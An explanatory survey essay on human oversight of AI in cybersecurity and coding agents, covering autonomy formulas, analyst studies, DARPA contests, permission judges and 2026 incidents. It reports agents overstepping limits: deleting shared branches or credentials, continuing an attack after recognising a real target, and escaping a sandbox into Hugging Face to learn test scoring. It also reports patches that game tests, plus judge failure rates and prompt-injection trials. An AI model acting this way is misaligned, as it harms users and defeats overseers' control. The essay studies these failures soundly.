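Suppose a designer weights complexity and risk at 0.5 each. Disconnecting the payment server has a complexity of 0.5 and a risk of 1, and trust in the tool is 0.8. The tool's autonomy is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.85, which falls between level 3 (0.7–0.8) and level 4 (0.9–1.0). Yet Mohsin and colleagues' example of level 2 (0.4–0.6) is a tool that waits for an analyst before isolating a critical server. For disconnecting the payment server to fall in level 2, trust would have to be between about 0.2 and 0.47.

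The formula gives this result because trust can cancel out risk. At a trust of 1, autonomy is also 1, however much damage the action could do. A tool with a long record of good decisions about laptops could therefore be allowed to shut down the payment system on its own. The formula reasonably expresses how the three quantities interact, but a designer who used it to set permissions would need a separate limit for dangerous actions.

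### Less authority for actions that are hard to undo

Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that a security tool's authority should narrow as its actions become harder to reverse, affect more of the network or change who has access to what. The tool may gather evidence or isolate a single laptop with little or no approval, because the effect is small and easy to reverse. Some riskier actions should need a person's approval, and others should be blocked entirely. He would enforce these limits through the tool's permissions, since an AI model may not always follow written instructions.

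This is a practitioner's advice, not a research finding, but it agrees with the calculation of when a question is worth asking, since there is little reason to wait for an answer when a mistake is easy to undo. Slankamenac would also leave the choice to the right people, a company's leaders, who would decide which processes must not stop and which can tolerate a tool that acts immediately, even if one or two percent of its actions are mistakes.

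The detector in the example falls far short of that standard, because 99% of its isolations would be mistakes. To reduce that to 2%, it could flag only about one harmless event in five million. A company could still let it isolate machines automatically, but only after further checks or for a narrow class of alerts that are nearly always real.

An apparently reversible action can still cause serious disruption. On 21 April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to mistake svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, for a virus. The software removed or quarantined the file without human approval, and affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. The Associated Press reported that some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

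A technician can restore one quarantined file on one computer. But the software made the same mistake on many computers at once and cut off the connection technicians would have used to repair them remotely, so they often had to fix each machine by hand. A rule based on reversibility should therefore account for how many times a tool could repeat an action before anyone noticed, and whether the means of undoing it would still work. For example, a company could let a tool isolate up to five machines an hour by itself and require approval for any more.

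The theft of data from the American retailer Target in 2013 shows the harm that can result from waiting for people to act. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's investigation in March 2014, a monitoring tool from the company FireEye detected the thieves' software on 30 November. Staff in Bangalore saw the alert and passed it on to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act. The thieves began to move the data out on 2 December, and Target confirmed the breach only after federal investigators contacted it in mid-December. By then, the thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers.

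The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's team had reportedly turned that option off. The team had about two days between the first alert and the first theft, which was enough time to approve the deletion, but nobody responded and the tool did nothing. Automatic deletion would have carried the kind of risk that McAfee's customers discovered. Target could instead have set the tool to block the affected machines from sending data out of the network if nobody responded within a set time, such as an hour, while leaving the tills running.

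### What analysts do with an AI's verdict

If a company keeps people involved, the benefit depends on how they use the software's output. There is still little evidence from working security centres. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarizes a study of one organisation, in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common use, at 31%, was to understand commands, such as a line of code from an alert. Another 22% involved writing or editing text. Banstola and colleagues write that the analysts in this study used the model to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves.

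Banstola and colleagues gave analysts more help than that. Their AI agent, the Companion, ran all the searches on each alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could read the centre's data but not change it. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts, and three of them handled 100.

The analysts kept at least some of the Companion's text in 91% of cases, but they agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. In 34 cases, they deleted its proposed action and recommended none. They never added a stronger action than the Companion suggested. The analysts therefore relied on the Companion much more to gather evidence than to interpret it.

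Many of the disagreements arose because the Companion couldn't look up what was normal at the university. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a connection through a Cloudflare tunnel, which lets outsiders reach a computer inside a private network. Such a connection might be alarming in a bank, but the analysts knew that university students set up tunnels all the time. A centre could partly fix this by giving the Companion a record of how analysts closed similar alerts, although the Companion would then be more likely to dismiss an attacker's use of the same kind of tunnel.

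Analysts hardly used the Companion until it began to attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Before that, they had to repeat its searches to check that it hadn't made up the results. In one case, it named a suspicious web domain that appeared nowhere in the evidence. An analyst discovered this by asking where the domain had come from.

The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30–50% of their time, based partly on the analysts' memory of how long the work took before. One analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes with the Companion, but had estimated that without it a routine alert took 8 minutes and a complex one 20 to 30. Nobody independently checked whether the closed alerts were harmless, so the accuracy of the analysts' verdicts is unknown. By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Bainbridge's warning about lost practice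 could apply to analysts like this one, who may be slower to notice a wrong verdict after a year without searching by hand.

A randomized trial gives stronger evidence about mistakes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money). Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was evaluating its own product, but some of the results are unfavorable to the agent.

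The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had labeled malicious at the front of the queue. The third had the same order but didn't know that an AI had arranged it. The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue: a malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict and a harmless one with a "malicious" verdict.

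Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it considers harmless, so analysts see only the rest. The gain falls to 3.1 times when the queue contains more malicious emails and the agent is less accurate, catching 80% of the malicious emails and being right about 80% of those it flags. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from shortening the queue, so most of the benefit comes from the agent making decisions in place of analysts rather than helping them decide.

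The planted errors show what happens when analysts do check the agent's work:

| Planted error | Missed with the agent's verdict | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email labelled "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

Only the first difference is large and statistically significant. When the agent wrongly labeled an attack "not malicious", analysts became almost three times as likely to miss it, even though they knew that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

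Bono concludes that analysts have little reason to look at emails the agent has cleared, since they will probably agree with it anyway. But analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, all of which would get through if nobody looked. The trial's table gives the time per email in seconds, but the totals add up only if the unit is minutes, at about 1.8 for a harmless email and 2.8 for a malicious one. Checking the 20 cleared emails in a queue would then take about 37 minutes and catch an attack about half the time, or one attack for every 70 minutes of work. A bank might consider that worthwhile. Hiding the agent's verdict might work better still, because analysts who didn't see one caught 83%.

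### Showing the defender what the attacker may do next

People steering a robot arm did better when they could see which object it had inferred as their goal. A defender might similarly benefit from a forecast of the attacker's next move. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) tested this in a simple game. Eighty software or IT services workers, recruited online, defended a six-node network for 40 rounds. In each round, the player chose one node to protect and an AI attacker chose one to attack. The attack succeeded if the player had not protected that node.

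Half the players saw only the possible payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw probabilities based on a model of the attacker. Players who saw the probabilities protected 85.9% of the data on average, compared with 85.3% for those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33), and the study was too small to detect anything but a fairly large effect. Players chose which version to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

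The scoring left little room for a forecast to help. The attacker could take at most one node in each round, so even a poor defender kept most of the data. If both sides chose nodes at random, the expected loss would be 5/6 × 1/6, or 13.9%, and the defender would protect 86.1%. The players scored slightly less than that, but their task was harder because the attacker moved mostly at random in the early rounds and then increasingly used what it had learned.

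A clearer result is that players tended to repeat a choice that had worked and abandon one that had failed. After a successful defence, they chose the same node again 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, the rates were 13% and 8%. Random choice would give 17%. The two automated defenders that Aref and colleagues ran for comparison didn't show this pattern. A real attacker who noticed the players' pattern could, after a successful attack, strike the node the defender had just been guarding, because the defender would probably have moved on.

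## Finding software flaws with and without human help

Attackers often get into a network through a flaw in its software, so defenders try to find and repair such flaws first. In 2016 and 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held contests in which machines had to find and repair flaws without human help. In 2017, researchers measured how much better a machine did when people helped it. Together with results from 2026, these tests show how the kind of human help that is useful has changed as the machines improved.

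### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven computer systems analysed programs they had never seen. They had to find flaws, prove the flaws were real by breaking into their rivals' copies, and protect their own copies with patches, which are changes that remove a flaw or make it harder to exploit. The teams could watch but not help, because an air gap physically separated them from the systems. The systems broke into 20 of the 82 programs.

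Installing a patch was not always worthwhile, because the system lost defence points for one round and the patch could slow the program down. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the team's own system, which came third. A few hours before the start, the team set it to install every acceptable patch immediately. They later calculated that it would have won if it had patched each flaw only after it could exploit the flaw itself, and that it would have scored slightly more even by doing nothing. The system followed its instructions, but the team had misjudged the contest, and no one could correct the mistake after the contest began.

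The winner, Mayhem, then competed against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. It scored 72,047 points, compared with 113,555 for the winning team, but was less than 2% behind the team in 14th place. Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. He ran the company that built Mayhem and mentored the winning human team. In his view, people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, while the machine was more precise and could examine far more software. His human team once suspected that a line of code was flawed but couldn't prove it, and Mayhem proved it in a fraction of a second.

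Mechanical Phish also took part in the DEF CON contest, but alongside its human makers. It recorded how they used each program and began its own searches from those recordings. More than half of the flaws the combined team found came from these searches.

### HaCRS, a machine that asks for help

In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues (2017) tested HaCRS, a human-assisted version of Mechanical Phish. Normally, a security researcher decides what to examine, runs a tool and judges the output. In HaCRS, the machine chooses the tasks, gives some of them to people and selects which results to keep. It can continue on its own if nobody is available.

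An automated system tests a program by running it on many slightly altered inputs. It keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and watches for crashes. When random changes stop reaching new code, a second automated method calculates which input would reach it. Both methods struggle when progress depends on knowing what the program is for. For example, one test program took pizza orders and expected the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. The automated methods reached 19% of its code, while people reached 52%.

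The helpers' task in HaCRS was to make a program do something it had not done in any earlier session. They saw a short description of the program, records of earlier sessions, and a window for using the program. The screen also listed messages the program could display but hadn't yet, suggested words the program might recognize, and showed how much new code the helper had reached. HaCRS then altered the helpers' sessions to search further, and could show the results to the next helper.

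Most of the helpers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and needed no knowledge of computer science. The 183 workers completed 802 tasks for $1 to $4 each, plus a small bonus for reaching more code. Five people with computing backgrounds but no training in security also helped with 23 of the programs.

The researchers ran each arrangement for eight hours on 85 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge:

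| Arrangement | Programs in which it found a flaw | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers alone | 0 | 47% |
| All helpers, no automation | 1 | 47% |
| Random changes alone | 28 | 43% |
| Both automated methods | 36 | 45% |
| Random changes and helpers | 48 | 52% |
| Both automated methods and helpers | 56 | 53% |

The helpers found almost nothing by themselves, but they raised the machine's total from 36 programs with random changes alone to 56, an increase of 55%. The second automated method added eight programs to the same 36, and the two together added 28, so the method and the helpers seem to have helped with different programs. All 20 programs that the helpers added were ones whose purpose a user could work out, such as games or menus. In a version of noughts and crosses, for example, the automated methods never won a round, but the helpers won easily,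 and the machine found a crash by altering one of their winning games.

The researchers spent about $1,100 on the workers across all their experiments, or at most $55 for each additional program. They had chosen the 85 programs from a set of 250 because these used text that people could read and type. All were small, and each was known to contain at least one flaw. The result shows that understanding a program's purpose helped, but not how much untrained helpers would add when searching a web browser for flaws. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues expected automation to eventually replace this kind of human intuition.

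### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, tested whether systems that used large language models could find and patch flaws in real open-source software. The organizers planted 63 flaws for the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. These are combined totals, so even the best single system may have fallen well short of them.

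The language models did some of the work that HaCRS had given to people. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that conventional automated testing could detect 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this testing missed, and the researchers credit most of the improvement to language models. The models could read a program's source code, work out what kind of input it expected, and write valid input. This gave them an advantage over HaCRS, which had to work without the source code.

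The contest also showed how much ordinary breakdowns can hurt an unattended system's score. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. The systems in second and third place largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered. A technician could probably have fixed a full disk quickly, but the teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them (*PatchIsland*, 2026). By 2025, human help might have been more useful for keeping these systems running than for finding flaws.

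People had also prepared the software before the contest began. Each scored project came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the software. The organizers excluded five projects from scoring because those projects had no harness.

The finalists found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and found that the systems had patched 12 of them.

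### AI models that search by themselves

By 2026, a general AI model could search real software for flaws with very little guidance. In April, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), this required no human intervention beyond an initial prompt. VentureBeat reports that one search campaign cost about $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

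Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

These results are strong evidence that a capable model no longer needs a person to guide each search, though people still choose which software to examine and pay for the work. Unlike the HaCRS researchers, who tested their system with and without human help, Anthropic did not compare the model alone with the model assisted by a human expert, so an expert might still find flaws that the model misses.

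### Confirming a flaw and judging its severity

A machine can confirm many flaws by running the program on an input that should make it fail, but this check can give the wrong result. In the AI Cyber Challenge, some systems discarded a real flaw because they ran the program only once, and it crashed only on the second run.

Flaws are harder to confirm without such an input. The contest included 13 warnings of the kind that code-checking tools produce; eight were real and five were false. Two systems that relied on a language model's judgement classified ten and nine of them correctly, while a system that called every warning real would have got eight right.

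Mythos Preview did much better, but human review was still useful. The model rated 6,202 of its reported flaws as high or critical severity. Security specialists, nearly all from six outside firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. At that rate, sending out all 6,202 reports unchecked would have given software maintainers almost 600 false ones. Many maintainers are volunteers who already receive large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. The figures justify a second check, but not necessarily by a person, since Anthropic did not report testing another AI model in that role.

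The model was less reliable at judging severity. The specialists agreed that 1,094 of the flaws were high or critical, so the model had overrated 31% of the real ones. Human review therefore still changes which flaws get attention first. However, the specialists looked only at flaws that the model had rated as serious, so the results don't show how often it underrates dangerous ones. Underrating a flaw could be a worse mistake, because it might then go unexamined for months.

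### Patches that pass the tests but change the program

The best evidence that people are still needed comes from patching. Zhang and colleagues had two simple AI agents write patches for the planted flaws. Experts then examined by hand the patches that passed every automated check, meaning the program still built, no longer crashed on the test input, and passed its own tests. They rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%).

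Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without repairing the error that caused it. Others broke the program's intended behaviour. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. The automated tests missed this because they covered only part of what the program was supposed to do.

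Most of the more elaborate systems in the contest did better than the laboratory agents. About 16% of the patches from Team Atlanta and 21% of those from the runner-up were wrong. A third team, Shellphish, had no incorrect patches, but Zhang and colleagues think this was partly due to its strict filtering and to which flaws it patched. Two other teams did worse than the laboratory agents, with accuracy of 32% and 23%, mostly because they submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. The laboratory agents used a model from early 2025, so newer models may make fewer mistakes. But a company can't tell from automated tests alone whether they do, since every patch the experts rejected had passed those tests.

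Reviewing each agent's patches took about one person-week, or roughly 45 minutes per patch. That labour is expensive compared with the $120 to $222 in model fees for each agent's entire set, but it is probably worthwhile for software that a hospital or bank depends on. A developer who knows the program might review the patches faster, and could turn the intended behaviour into a new test that the next patch would have to pass.

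### Deciding whom to tell, and when

Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software also has to decide when to disclose it. By convention, the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes the flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is available if the patch comes first. Publishing too early helps attackers, while waiting too long leaves users unaware of the danger.

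None of these projects tested whether a machine could make this decision well. In the AI Cyber Challenge, people handled the disclosure of the real flaws. Anthropic follows a written policy but adjusts it when maintainers ask. Some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Others wanted reports immediately, without further checks, and the company sent 1,129 such reports. A model cannot learn these preferences from the code, so even a very capable one would need to ask the maintainers or follow rules people had agreed on.

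By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. It had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws. Few were patched partly because many of the 90-day disclosure periods had only recently begun, and partly because maintainers had limited capacity. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. A volunteer who fixed them one at a time would finish six in 90 days, so if a model reported ten at once, the other four could become public before they were fixed.

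## Judging whether an AI agent's action is one the user wanted

A coding agent edits files and runs commands for a developer. The developer describes the result they want but rarely lists what the agent may do to get there, so the agent, or whatever checks its actions, has to infer what is allowed.

### What "clean up my old branches" permits

This gap led to a mistake at Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program. Developers usually keep local copies on their own computers, while the team keeps shared copies on a server. The agent found shared branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

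Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define this kind of mistake formally. Let A be the set of actions that a request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if it is outside A and either changes something or reads sensitive information, such as a password file. But users almost never write A down. Which actions belong in A depends on what the user would have agreed to, so deciding whether an action is authorised means inferring the user's intent.

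A coding agent can get the user's goal right and still do something the user never wanted, which is a different error from a robot misjudging the goal and reaching for the wrong cup. In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, the user asked for a folder of five files to be tidied. Three of the four agents shown also deleted the only copy of some production credentials, the passwords and keys that a live system uses. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have counted those runs as successes.

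The possible actions in the branch example can be sorted as follows:

| Action | Status | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete local copies of the user's finished branches | Asked for | When each branch last changed, and whether its work is now in the main program |
| Look up which branches are finished | Implied, because the task can't be done without it | Whether the lookup only reads information |
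| Delete the shared copies | Merely not forbidden | The user's answer, a team rule about finished branches, and whether colleagues still use them |
| Change access rights so that a protected branch can be deleted | Forbidden | The protection itself; only someone with authority over it can lift it |

*SNARE* (2026) uses a simpler division, in which a request explicitly allows an action, explicitly denies it or doesn't mention it. Both middle rows fall into the last category. An agent couldn't even look up the branches if it treated silence as refusal, and it would delete the shared copies if it treated silence as permission.

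The agent can check the dates by itself, but the project's files may not show whether the user wants the shared copies deleted. Even asking the user may not be enough for the protected branch, because she may want it deleted but not be the person entitled to decide.

Current agents often guess badly at what the user wants. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, 2026) tested them on vague instructions for running software systems, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Vagueness about the target did the most harm. The agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that an action could affect many other things.

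Users can help by stating the limits. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on 76 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the request spelled out what the user consented to. Without that text, the share of overeager runs rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger and more varied set of tasks. A phrase such as "local copies only" is therefore worth adding, though it may help less than the first test suggests.

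### Four ways to check an agent's actions

Developers of coding agents have four main designs to choose from, and many products combine them.

| Design | How it works | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action | The agent waits for the user to approve each command | Constant interruptions | The user approves without reading |
| Fixed permission lists | Rules allow or block commands that match a pattern | Someone has to write and update the rules | A rule is too broad, or a permitted command has an unexpected effect |
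| Automated judge | A second AI model checks each action against the user's request | Extra computing and a short delay | The judge mistakes a related request for consent |
| Supervision with interruption | The agent works while the user watches and can stop it | The user's continued attention | The user steps in too late |

### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate isn't bad in itself, but an experiment in the same article suggests that many people approve without reading.

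Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused the command, while Anthropic's automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A person would have added little as a second check, because testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the judge let through.

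Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own work was at risk might read more carefully. Low stakes don't explain the drop in longer sessions as well. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so some of the drop could reflect differences between testers.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people do read some questions. In the branch example, the agent could present one list of everything it intends to delete, with the shared copies marked, instead of asking about each command.

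Asking can also restrain the agent. Qu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks off, but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing. Across the models tested, the range was 0.2–4.5% for OpenHands and 5.4–27.7% for three less restrictive products. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, though its figures exclude runs that timed out. No real users answered the questions, so the study doesn't measure how much of this benefit would remain once people began to approve everything.

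Many users avoid the questions by writing permission rules, which are often very broad. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands automatically. It says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed tools such as Python that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

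A narrow rule can fail too, because the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes temporary files before a program is rebuilt. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Fixed rules still suit some decisions. A rule that allowed the agent to delete local branches but not shared ones would have prevented the mistake at Anthropic, but the rule couldn't determine which local branches the user considers old.

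### How often automated judges are wrong

An automated judge is meant to handle requests that are too varied for fixed rules and too frequent for a person to review. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan.

In the design Anthropic first described, actions that only read information and edits to files inside the project go ahead unchecked. For nearly everything else, an AI model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

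The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the judge to approve a bad action, but it can also leave the judge unable to determine where the agent got a name. For example, if the user never mentioned a certain branch, the judge can't tell whether the agent found it on the server or made it up.

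OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what it can reach. Its judge reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the judge approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

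Error rates vary enormously with the test:

| Test | Unwanted actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by its employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| OpenAI, artificial cases of overeager behaviour | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests users had approved |
| Independent test with ambiguous requests | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

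The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of its misses, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

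*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the judge on 128 requests in which the targets the user meant were next to similar ones that belonged to someone else or to another system. In one of the four tasks, cleaning up branches, the judge allowed 17 of the 22 unsafe actions and blocked two of the ten safe ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were designed to be ambiguous and Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Part of the gap also comes from actions the judge never checked. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes by editing project files, which auto mode allows without a check, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. The judge still allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. Anthropic has since given its judge more information about the project, including whether a command would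 discard unsaved work, so the current version may do better.

Auto mode may still be safer than the habits it replaces. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

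Wu and colleagues tried to give the judge better evidence. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox first, shows the judge a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the judge blocks the command. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command destroyed a file. Each task was paired with a safe version that had the same request and command.

Without the report, their judge blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With it, these rates fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but both the agent and the judge ran on other companies' models in this test, so the figure is weak evidence of how auto mode performs with Anthropic's models.

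This method shows what a command does, such as deleting 14 branches, but not whether the user wanted all 14 deleted. The sandbox also can't undo effects outside it, so Caper blocks network access. The judge would therefore see an attempt to contact the shared server, but not which branches the server would have deleted.

Judging consent also requires knowing whose words count. In *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every tool call tested when the instruction appeared in the user's own message. This is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but an instruction hidden in a web page or file should not count as consent. Anthropic commissioned a test from the company Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts to plant instructions this way succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, welcomed the result but wanted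 more independent confirmation.

### Letting the agent work and stepping in

People rely less on approvals as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises above 40% after about 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of steps at which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

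The agent does some of the supervision itself by asking questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's account of the same research, found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions matter more as sessions get longer. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and few users will watch closely for that long.

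Interruption works for a task that goes wrong slowly, such as a long rewrite in the wrong style. It works much less well against a single command that deletes a shared branch, because the deletion is over before the user has read the command. Wu and colleagues' results illustrate how hard it is to repair damage afterwards, although in their test the agent rather than the user reviewed the changes. A system called YoloFS showed the agent what each command had changed and let it undo the changes. The agent did so in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. In a second set of tasks, some of the harm came from sending out credentials, which cannot be undone.

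### Misjudging the limits and ignoring them

An agent can act outside its scope because it is wrong about what is allowed, or because it continues despite having good reason to know that the action isn't allowed. Both failures can produce the same command. One way to distinguish them is to see what the agent does when it is told that the action isn't allowed.

Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 includes examples of both. Three of its models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the models were instructed to attack a target and told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which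 left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spanning six runs.

At the start of those runs, the instructions were to attack the target. A model that interpreted them perfectly would have begun the same way, because the people who wrote them were wrong about the facts.

According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, an internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing the same about its own target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The third model, Claude Mythos 5, released malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. The faulty setup explains why the research model and Opus 4.7 began, but not why Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic says that the safeguards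 on its public models would have blocked this behaviour.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, fits the second failure more clearly. According to Anthropic's summary of OpenAI's 21 July disclosure, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and then entered Hugging Face's live systems. Willison wrote at the time that the aim was to get the answers to the test. But METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the agents pursued a better result by crossing a barrier meant to contain them.

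Human supervision also came too late. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in a fully simulated setting. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that an early version of OpenAI's model attacked targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the public version would do this. The rate also doesn't show whether the model misjudged the scope or ignored it.

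OpenAI then shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Better intent inference could prevent many failures of the first kind. The agent that deleted shared branches needed to estimate more accurately what its user meant, or to be uncertain enough to ask. Accurate facts about the setting matter as much, because even a perfect understanding of the instructions would not have revealed that Anthropic's supposedly simulated targets were real.

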